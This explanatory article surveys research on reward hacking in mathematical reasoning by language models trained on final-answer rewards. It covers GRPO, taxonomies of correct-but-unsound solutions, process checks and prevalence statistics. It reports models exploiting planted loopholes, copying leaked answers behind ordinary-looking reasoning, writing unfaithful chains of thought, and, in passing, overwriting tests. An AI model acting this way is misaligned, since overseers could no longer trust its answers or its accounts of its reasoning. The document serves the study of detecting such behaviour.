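# Detecting reward hacking in mathematical reasoning by checking the reasoning as well as the answer

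## What is reward hacking in mathematics?

Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing what the system's designers meant the reward to measure. In mathematics, this usually means that a language model gets credit for a correct final answer even though its solution gives no good reason to believe that answer. The model may have guessed, recalled the result from its training data, picked it up from a hint in the question, or made a mistake that happened not to affect the answer. The problem arises because reasoning models learn much of their mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. When a program can compute the score, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes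 it as the dominant way of scaling up reasoning in language models.

### How a model learns from final answers

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek described an influential version of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training problem comes with a reference answer. The model in training, called the policy, writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) and then puts a final answer in a box. A short program compares the boxed answer with the reference and gives a reward if they match. A second, equally weighted reward is for the layout of the response. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference is called an outcome reward.

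The rule for updating the policy is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024 and which, according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), has worked well in both informal and formal mathematics. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, sixteen in DeepSeek's case, and a solution with reward rᵢ receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

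The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the sixteen rewards. According to *COPO* (2025), training makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. For example, if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen solutions reach the correct answer, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of those four solutions then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole solution, so a false step in a solution that reaches the correct answer also gets +1.73. If all sixteen solutions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. According to *RePO* (2025), this is a particular problem when tasks are too easy or too hard.

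This recipe raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement alone, without first imitating worked examples. DeepSeek's researchers used this crude reward for reasoning tasks instead of learned reward models (neural networks that grade a response) because they had seen large-scale training exploit such models. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to hack as long as the verifier is trustworthy. But these rewards are reliable only for judging the answer.

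### What the outcome reward leaves out

Dividing both numbers in 16/64 by 16 simplifies the fraction to 1/4. Striking out the 6 in each number also leaves 1/4, but this method is invalid and rarely gives the right result. It would turn 26/64 into 2/4, for example, when the true value is 13/32. The checking program still gives full reward for striking out the 6s in 16/64, because the answer is correct. If three of the four successful solutions in a group divide by 16 and the other strikes out the 6s, all four receive the same +1.73. Training then makes both methods more likely.

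A solution is sound if each written step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the steps together establish the answer. The digit-striking solution is correct but unsound. Several papers call such solutions "false positives" because the grader passed them when it arguably should not have.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a model trained only on final answers. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

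Outcome rewards discourage bad reasoning somewhat. If the training set also contained 26/64, striking out the 6s would give a wrong answer there and be penalised. Uesato and colleagues expect wrong steps to spoil the answer more often in mathematics than in other domains. The unsound methods most likely to survive training are therefore those that keep being rewarded, such as guessing from a small range of plausible values or copying an answer that has leaked into the question.

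Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the gap its first formal definition. They distinguish a proxy reward, which training uses, from the true reward, which the designers care about. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The two rewards are a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

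J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes the model worse. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 problems correctly, all with sound reasoning, while model B answers 70 correctly but only 50 of them with sound reasoning. Model B scores higher on the outcome reward and model A scores higher on a reward for sound solutions, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

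Leaving something out of a reward does not always cause such a reversal. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no worse cleaning plan scores above a better one. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The two-room reward is safe only for a limited set of policies. When all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, they proved that any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. The theorem shows that a reversal is possible, but whether a particular training run ends up at the worse policy is an empirical question.

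In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish the proxy reward in mathematics, which depends only on whether the final answer matches, from the true reward, which also requires a complete and sound process. They define a loophole as a flaw that lets a model collect the reward without solving the problem, and they built two into training on mathematics. One put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. The other was a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. Models learned to use both, often while producing reasoning that looked ordinary.

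An experiment outside mathematics suggests how little an outcome reward depends on the quality of a model's reasons. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used access-control rules, where a computer can list every set of facts that suffices for a decision to allow or block a request, so they could score a model's stated reasons exactly. Given pairs of explanations of unequal quality, a reward for the decision alone favoured the worse one with probability 0.504, counting ties as half, which is about chance. When they trained a small model on that reward, 137 of 150 steps carried no learning signal, because every sampled explanation already contained the right decision and all the advantages were therefore zero. The score for the reasons went from 0.731 to 0.714, so in this case the outcome reward neither improved the reasons nor made them much worse.

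### Right, sound and faithful

Three questions about a solution are easily confused: whether the answer is right, whether the written argument establishes it, and whether the model used that argument to reach it. The third question is about faithfulness. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Here are four invented solutions to the problem of simplifying 16/64.

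| What the model wrote | How it got the answer | Right? | Sound? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both numbers by 16, which gives 1/4. | By that division | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strike out the 6s, which leaves 1/4. | By striking out the 6s | Yes | No | Yes |
| Divide both numbers by 16, which gives 1/4. | By copying 1/4 from a note in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Divide both numbers by 16. As 64 ÷ 16 = 3, the result is 1/3. | By that faulty division | No | No | Yes |

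The solution with the copied answer is word for word the same as the one produced by doing the division, so nobody could tell them apart by reading them. By contrast, the model that struck out the 6s used a bad method but described it accurately.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they relate. It need not mention every internal computation. The paper gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If someone adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, a model may still work through Pythagoras's theorem, then copy 32 at the end without mentioning the hint. The paper also describes a case in which a model's written steps give the hypotenuse as 16, but a later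 step uses the correct 13 without comment. That solution is unsound because following it literally would give the wrong perimeter, and unfaithful because the model must have done some of the work without writing it down.

The terminology varies. Barez and colleagues list soundness among the marks of a faithful explanation, though they don't strictly require it, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. It is simpler to keep faithfulness and soundness separate. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithfulness alone in a useful way. Information should travel from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and reasoning is unfaithful when a direct path from prompt to answer bypasses the chain of thought.

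Human labels suggest that the correctness of an answer and the faithfulness of its reasoning do not always match in practice. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label solutions by four language models to questions in logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. The experts judged 185 of the 790 solutions with correct answers unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful. These labels are indirect evidence, since the experts saw only the text and had to infer the process that produced it. More than half of the unfaithful cases were labeled that way because of breaks in the chain of reasoning, which are closer to unsoundness than to unfaithfulness.

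### Four kinds of process check

A process check tests how a model reached an answer rather than whether the answer is right. A judge is a language model that reads a solution and grades it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains one to give a proof 1, 0.5 or 0 according to its rigour. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the PRM's estimates of the probability that each step is correct to score the whole solution. A test of the model's behaviour or internals looks for evidence beyond the written solution. Wang and colleagues, for instance, cut the chain of thought short to see whether the model can already produce the rewarded answer. A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a proof in a strict formal language only if every step follows by fixed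 rules.

Judges, PRMs and proof checkers assess soundness, while only tests of behaviour or internals directly assess faithfulness. A soundness check can flag a sound solution (a false alarm) or pass an unsound one (a miss). Judges and PRMs are learned models, so a policy trained against them may learn to exploit their errors, which is why DeepSeek avoided learned graders.

### Why alignment researchers care

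Reaching the right answer by luck does little harm on an exam with an answer key. Uesato and colleagues accept that outcome feedback is appropriate where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, as when a user can quickly validate the final answer. They are concerned with errors that checking the answer misses. An answer key can be used to reject a bad solution only if its final answer is wrong.

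The larger concern is problems without an answer key. Shao and colleagues point to open problems, whose solutions are unknown, and to theorem proving, where the goal is the derivation itself and there may be no final answer to compare. They report that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs, and often approve flawed proofs when asked to check them. A high score on problems with known answers is therefore a weak reason to trust a model's argument on a problem without a known answer.

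Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, made a general version of this argument before reasoning models became widespread. The research organisation Ought (2022) argued that supervising a system's process allows training on tasks where outcomes are not available, such as long-range forecasting and theoretical research, and avoids the risk that the system games the outcome measure. Lightman and colleagues add that process supervision directly rewards a model for following reasoning that humans endorse.

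Helff and colleagues observed reward hacking when they asked models to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. Some models instead listed each train's label. The lists passed because the verifier checked only whether the output gave the right labels for the examples, but they contained no rule for labelling a new train. The shortcut appeared in models trained with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5, but not in models trained without them, such as GPT-4o. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone does not show that the training reward caused the shortcut.

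## When does a correct answer rest on an unsound route?

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan et al., 2025) identifies six ways in which flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer. The researchers studied 680 solutions to 170 competition and benchmark problems, produced by Qwen3-4B, a small model that they had trained only on final answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the list of flaws. Four annotators with mathematical training then checked the solutions, and the researchers revised the list to fit the findings.

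| Kind | Example | Why the answer is still right | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | The pattern does hold | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 when the true value is 5 | The problem asks only for the absolute value of x | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | The solution is x = 2 | 34 |
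| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | In this problem it is | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 when the true value is 7/22 | The problem asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Miracle Steps | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73 | 73 is correct, though nothing before it leads there | 21 |

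Striking out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 is another of their examples of numerical coincidence. The kinds of error differ a good deal in seriousness. One extra line would often fix the most common kind, neglecting a precondition, but some solutions can't be repaired. In one problem, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The model should have undone all three moves six times. It counted each single move as a whole round, so it undid the process only twice. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct, because any two rounds bring a point back to where it was. With five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct (7, 3).

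Yuan and colleagues suspect that Miracle Steps occur when the model recalls the answer from memory but cannot reconstruct an argument for it. To test this, they made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 top-ranked answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the Miracle Steps cases, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions. This fits their suspicion, but 64 answers is a lot to allow, and a correct answer that is merely easy to guess would also turn up often. They describe the link between recall and Miracle Steps as a correlation.

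### Guesses, slips and gaps

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a shorter list of flaws for olympiad-style problems. Graduate students with competition experience sorted the flawed solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into guessing, circular reasoning, inequality errors, calculation errors and other logical fallacies. Logical fallacies made up 59.8% of the flawed solutions and guessing 34.1%.

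One of the guesses was on a problem about the polynomial x⁵ − 10x³ + ax² + bx + c, whose five roots are all real. The problem asks how large the largest root, m, can be. The model assumed that the other four roots are equal, which gives m = 4. This shows that m can be 4 but doesn't rule out larger values, which takes a short proof. The five roots add up to 0 and their squares add up to 20, so the other four roots have sum −m and their squares have sum 20 − m². The squares of four real numbers with sum −m add up to at least m²/4, so 20 − m² ≥ m²/4, which gives m ≤ 4. Even a proof this short takes work to find, and guessing avoids that work. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduces a set of olympiad-level tests, notes that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it.

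The inequality error comes from a problem about an unknown function. In simplified notation, the model inferred that A ≥ y from A + B ≥ C + y and C ≤ B. This does not follow, because A = 1, B = 5, C = 2 and y = 3 satisfy both premises but not the conclusion. The conclusion happens to be true of the functions that solve the problem, so the final answer was right. In a problem about divisors, a model ruled out numbers with exactly two prime factors and then wrote that "similar contradictions arise" for all the others. Guo and colleagues class this as both a fallacy and a guess. Circular reasoning means assuming what the argument is supposed to prove, for example deriving two equal angles from two equal sides and then the equal sides from the equal angles.

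The two lists overlap, and the same solution can get different labels. One geometry solution "simplifies" 5(x − 3)/(x − 5) to 3, which is the correct answer. The two are equal only when x = 0, which is impossible because x is the length of a side of a triangle. Guo and colleagues call this a calculation error, but it also fits the description of a Miracle Step. Annotators also have trouble with such labels. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested an error-type label in a pilot study of physics solutions. Annotators used two of the available types for 74.5% of their judgements, and the researchers dropped the label. The counts for each kind are therefore rough.

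Researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Guo and colleagues require every step to be sound, so a gap makes a solution flawed. Yeadon and colleagues count only false claims. They don't mark a plausible claim as an error just because its justification is incomplete, and they allow a model to try an approach and abandon it. If a solution checks n² + n for three values and then asserts the general rule, it is flawed under the stricter standard but could pass under the looser one because the rule is true.

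A strict standard can also condemn a solution that does establish its answer. In one of Guo and colleagues' problems, an intelligence station picks a password each week at random from the three, out of four, that it did not use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the problem asks for the probability that it uses A in week 7. The model correctly found that the probability Pₙ for week n satisfies

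Pₙ₊₁ = (1 − Pₙ)/3

and worked through the weeks to reach 61/243, the right answer. It then checked this with a general formula that had a wrong sign, made a second sign error that cancelled the first, and got 61/243 again. The annotators marked the solution as flawed, and it does contain false statements. But the answer doesn't depend on them, and deleting the check would leave a sound solution.

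### Bypassing the skill being tested

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different fault, "solution hacking", in solutions to benchmark problems that are meant to measure particular abilities. A solution is a hack if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the ability the problem targets with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a legitimate way of exercising that ability. The shortcut may find or confirm the answer, but it does not validly derive it. Experts may accept several methods, so a solution is not a hack merely because it differs from the reference solution.

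Three tests put the definition into practice:

1. Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem targets? Guessing an incidental intermediate value does not count.
2. Does it replace the targeted ability, or is it another legitimate way of using that ability?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it show only that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can therefore be a hack in one solution and legitimate in another. Ren and colleagues draw the boundary as follows.

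| Hack | Legitimate use of the same technique |
|---|---|
| Recalling or guessing an answer and checking it against conditions that other answers might also meet | Testing candidates where this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive |
| Asserting a formula as "known" at the step that should derive it | Citing an established theorem and applying it correctly |
| Inferring a general rule from a few cases | Covering every case or proving the rule |
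| Searching numerically when the problem calls for an analytical derivation | Using a computation to verify a result already derived |
| Silently dropping a condition and solving an easier problem | Stating and justifying an approximation that the task permits |

Two chemistry solutions illustrate the first row. Asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, a model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fits. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its solution did not rule them out. In a similar problem about another salt, a model first derived an equation that any candidate had to satisfy, then tried iron and used the same equation to rule out the alternatives.

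The most common hack in mathematics was guessing a formula, which made up 44% of the hacks that the AI judges flagged. For instance, one model had to find the longest possible tour of 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. It asserted a general formula, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. The labels for the type of hack are no more reliable than those in the other classifications. In an early round of the study, an expert and an AI judge agreed on the type in only 47.8% of the 67 solutions that both had flagged as hacks.

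### A shortcut that establishes the answer

The paper's main mathematical example doesn't fit the paper's own definition. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model calculated the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3, and reasoned that the primes must be near it. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied candidate sequences until one gave N. Ren and colleagues consider this a hack on all three tests. On the third, they object that the search "verifies only that the discovered candidate matches the given product".

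For this problem, checking that the six primes multiply to N is enough, because every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, apart from the order of the factors. In a smaller case, three consecutive primes with product 1001 must lie around its cube root, which is about 10. Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1001 and all three numbers are prime, no other set of primes has that product.

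The argument depends on the six numbers being prime. Dividing each by every prime up to 447 would show whether they are, but the model has to do the divisions, not just report them. In another solution, a model claimed to have exhaustively checked the primality of a number that equals 23² × 1867. The AI judge accepted this claim, and a human expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

Once the six numbers are confirmed to be prime, the search establishes the answer. It may still bypass the number theory the problem was supposed to test, although Ren and colleagues don't say what derivation they had in mind. Their paper opens with a similar example, in which a model solves a quadratic equation by trying values until it finds the roots. A quadratic has at most two roots, so a model that finds two has solved it.

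Unsound reasoning and failure to use the intended method are therefore different faults. A model can use the intended method and still make a false step, and the search for six primes is sound even though it isn't the intended method. The search is good enough for someone who just needs the primes, but not for an examiner who wants to know whether the model can do number theory. Ren and colleagues accept that whether a solution counts as hacking depends on what the problem is designed to test. When they tried an early version of their judge on questions that test knowledge, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions, even though such questions call for recalling the answer. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write scoring guides for training and told it to give credit for any valid method. This seems safer for a training reward, since penalising unintended methods would also penalise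 sound solutions that nobody had anticipated.

In practice, reward hacking and wrong steps often occur together. Ren and colleagues gave 226 solutions with correct answers to an AI checker that looks only for wrong steps. It found no error in 14.7% of the 109 hacks, but flagged 53.0% of the 117 clean solutions for local slips. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that hacking and wrong steps are distinct. But the checker found errors in about 85% of the hacks, so most of them seem to have contained a wrong step.

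### Do these cases deserve the name "reward hacking"?

Researchers use the word "hacking" for at least three things. The broadest usage covers any flawed route to a right answer. Guo and colleagues call each of their cases "a clear example of reward hacking", including the password problem with its two sign errors. Yuan and colleagues treat the many correct-but-unsound solutions they found as evidence of reward hacking. This usage includes everything from a wild guess to a failure to check that x is not 0. It excludes cases where a model copies a leaked answer and then writes a sound derivation of it, because the usage applies only to flaws in the written reasoning.

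Ren and colleagues treat a hack as a shortcut that avoids the skill being tested. Their judging rules exempt honest errors and match the expected rigour to the level of the problem. They also apply the term to the search for six primes, although that search is sound. They measured hacking on benchmarks, where the model earns no reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for models learning to exploit a badly specified reward during training, and "specification gaming" for models exploiting a flawed task once they are in use. By that convention, solution hacking on a benchmark is at most specification gaming.

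Wang and colleagues define hacking most narrowly. They label a response as hacking if it earns the reward only because of a loophole, which they test by removing or altering the loophole. This definition covers copied answers, however good the reasoning looks, and wrong answers, such as a negative number that a faulty grader accepts. It excludes nearly all the cases described above, where the answer is right and would satisfy any grader that checks only answers.

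| Solution | Flawed route | Shortcut past the tested skill | Passes only through a loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the intended method but forgets to check that x is not 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Infers a rule from three cases when the problem calls for a proof | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finds six consecutive primes by search | No | Yes, according to Ren and colleagues | No |
| Gives a flawless derivation but took the answer from a leak and would fail without it | No | No | Yes |

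The disagreement is partly about what counts as a loophole. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment that let a model bypass the challenge, and calls the boundary fuzzy. A grader that accepts negative numbers is a flaw in the reward, while an answer left in the prompt is a gap in the environment. Rewarding the final answer without checking the reasoning could also count as a flaw in the reward. Under Wang and colleagues' definition of the true reward, every solution that reaches a correct answer through unsound reasoning earns credit it should not get. These cases are all milder than what Helff and colleagues call environmental hacking, in which a model interferes with the grader, for example by overwriting the tests its code has to pass.

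These labels don't distinguish honest mistakes from learned strategies, which differ in their cause. An honest mistake happens in an attempt to solve the problem, and could as easily have led to a wrong answer. A strategy is learned if training made it more likely because it earned rewards, so it should become more common as training continues and appear mainly where it is rewarded.

It is hard to tell an arithmetic slip from a copied answer in a single solution. One of Wang and colleagues' models had to count the ways of arranging seven books on a shelf. It wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although the product is 96. The correct answer is 48, and the researchers had put it in the prompt. Without that information, the error looks like an arithmetic slip. They showed that copying was a learned strategy by comparing models trained with and without such leaks. The model trained with leaks failed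 when they removed or replaced the hint, while the one trained without them behaved differently.

The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is weaker. One model that Ren and colleagues examined wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate and checking it. The model gambled deliberately, but its output doesn't show where it learned to do so. Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards teach the habit, since guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, but they didn't test this with a training experiment. Yeadon and colleagues more cautiously treat the errors in the solutions they examined as genuine mistakes, and say only that a correct answer with a reasoning error "shares a structural feature with reward hacking".

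That wording suits a single flawed solution better than an accusation of cheating would. If reward hacking means only scoring well without doing the intended work, it includes accidents during training and doesn't imply a strategy. Accidents can still matter, because GRPO reinforces a harmless mistake along with the rest of a successful solution.

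## How often are correct answers reached by unsound reasoning?

Published estimates of the share of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning range from about 1% to more than 90%. The studies used different problems, models and standards of rigour, so no single figure applies to mathematics in general. They also divide by different totals. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right and reasons soundly on 40 of those, the other 40 correct answers are 50% of its correct answers but 40% of all its solutions.

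### What human markers found

Guo and colleagues collected 146 competition problems with definite answers and gave them to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Graduate students marked the reasoning and reviewed each label in three rounds, with a different annotator each time. The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but gave sound solutions to only 39.7%.

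| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Sound solutions | Sound share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 | 53.8% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset from Nvidia | 56 | 52 | 30 | 57.7% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 49.6% |

None of the IMO solutions was sound, but there were only 13. If one in five such solutions were sound, a sample of 13 would still contain no sound ones about 5% of the time. The standard was also strict. The password solution was counted as unsound because of two sign errors in an unnecessary check.

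In Guo and colleagues' sample of OpenMathReasoning solutions, 22 of the 52 correct answers (42.3%) had flawed reasoning, according to the counts in their table. They warn that training on such data could spread bad reasoning. Their text mistakenly says that 57.7% of the sampled solutions contain flaws, but the table gives 57.7% as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

Annotators in Yuan and colleagues' study found unsound reasoning in 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) from Qwen3-4B, the small model trained only on final answers. The researchers report results by benchmark only for a combined set, which adds solutions from a second model they had trained to reason more soundly. In that set, the unsound share was 14% on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, so the share doesn't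 follow difficulty exactly, although the AIME figure comes from only 71 solutions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used a more lenient standard, under which annotators could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math, which predate models that write long chains of thought. The share of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning again rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. Specialisation seemed to matter more than size. On AIME problems, this share was lower for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters than for a general-purpose model with 70 billion.

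The larger model often omitted the derivation entirely. When asked for a ratio of two sums over pairs of subsets, it wrote seven steps, with headings such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes" and "Simplify the formula", but never wrote down a formula. It still gave the correct answer, 245.

Models released around the same time can differ considerably in how often they reach correct answers by unsound reasoning. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs judged by humans, compares accuracy on final answers with accuracy when the proof must also be correct. When a correct proof was required, accuracy fell by only 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3.

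### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers often let a model try each problem many times and measure pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts reaches the correct answer. This measure counts answers reached by luck, which become more likely as N grows. If an unsound method reaches the correct answer to a problem 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts reaches it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. With 1,024 attempts, it is almost certain.

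Yuan and colleagues therefore also report Verified Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has both the correct answer and reasoning that a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the answer-trained Qwen3-4B had a Verified Pass@1024 of 26.7%, compared with an ordinary Pass@1024 of about 58%, a gap of 31.2 points. The verified score seemed to level off at around 64 attempts, while the ordinary score kept rising.

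AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a Pass@1024 of about 64%. An ordinary score of 58% after that many attempts is therefore no evidence of mathematical ability. The verified score is more informative, but luck can inflate it too, because a problem counts as solved if the judge misses just one unsound solution in 1,024 attempts.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found a gap between automatic and human marking at every number of attempts they tried, up to 256. They also compared Pass@N with best-of-N, which counts only the one solution that a reward model picks from the N. Pass@N scored far higher under automatic marking, which suggests that choosing better among the attempts would bring large gains. Its lead was considerably smaller under human marking, because many of the extra correct answers came with unsound solutions.

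To test whether stronger models also produce unsound solutions, Yuan and colleagues assembled a challenge set of 32 problems. Qwen3-4B had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Four stronger models then tried each problem once, and human annotators marked the results.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
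| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These percentages show that the problem isn't confined to small models. They aren't typical rates, though, because the researchers chose problems that are easy to get right by unsound means. The annotators also found o4-mini's terse solutions hard to assess, which may have raised its count.

One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

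(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab

A short proof uses the fact that p + q ≥ 2√(pq) for positive p and q, with equality only when p = q. Applying this to the three brackets gives lower bounds of 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), whose product is 32ab. The equation therefore holds only when the two terms in every bracket are equal, which is true for exactly one pair, a = 1/2 and b = 1.

Claude Sonnet 4 found this pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and declared it the only one. GPT-5 did not check for a zero denominator when simplifying. The annotators marked both solutions as unsound, although Claude's leaves out the main part of the proof and GPT-5's omits only a check.

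### Counting every gap

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) reports some of the largest drops in accuracy when the reasoning is checked as well as the answer. It uses 200 new problems written by IMO-level medalists. In some, the task is to find the best constant in an inequality, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. In others, it is to decide which of two expressions is larger.

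Such answers are much easier to find than to prove. Setting a = b = 1 shows that C cannot exceed 2, and trying a few other values suggests that 2 always works. Proving that it always works takes another step, such as observing that (√a − √b)² is never negative.

A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed checks by five AI judges. One checked the answer, and the others looked for generalisation from examples, logical gaps, decimal approximations in place of exact values, and miscalculations.

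| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and accepted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average over the models tested | 43.0% | 5.0% |

Of these three models, o3 ranked last on answers but first on solutions that the judges accepted. A limit on the length of solutions may have held it back. When the researchers raised the limit, its score for fully correct solutions levelled off at around 31%.

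Most of the faults were missing justifications. On average, the judges found logical gaps in 85.0% of a model's solutions and generalisation from examples in 59.7%, but miscalculations in only 6.8%. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. A marker who penalised only false statements would probably have passed many more of the solutions. The low scores are good evidence that the models did not write complete proofs, even though the prompt asked for rigorous steps, but weaker evidence that their arguments were wrong.

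### Shortcuts on harder benchmarks

The most recent large count comes from Ren and colleagues, who examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each solution used a shortcut in place of the skill being tested. Their hack ratio is the share of all solutions, right or wrong, that the panel flagged. For comparison, the researchers also examined 603 solutions to easy problems.

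| Problems | Hack ratio, all models | Strongest current version of each model family | Mathematics only, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: textbook problems and the easier part of MATH | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Medium: competition problems | 28.3% | 16.1% | 38.3% |
| Hard: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult expert-level questions | 37.4% | 26.3% | 41.3% |

Only strong models took the easy set, so the figures for all models exaggerate the effect of difficulty. The second column is a fairer comparison and still shows a steep rise.

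The hack ratio includes failed shortcuts, which earn no credit on a benchmark. The share of *correct* answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model that the researchers included as a deliberately weak reference. Ren and colleagues use this share to calculate derivation-adjusted accuracy, which credits a solution only if its answer is correct and the panel did not flag it:

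derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − flagged share of correct answers)

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers as reached by a shortcut. Its derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts only the correct answers that weren't flagged, is therefore 48.1% × 0.79 = 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Flagged share of correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
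|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

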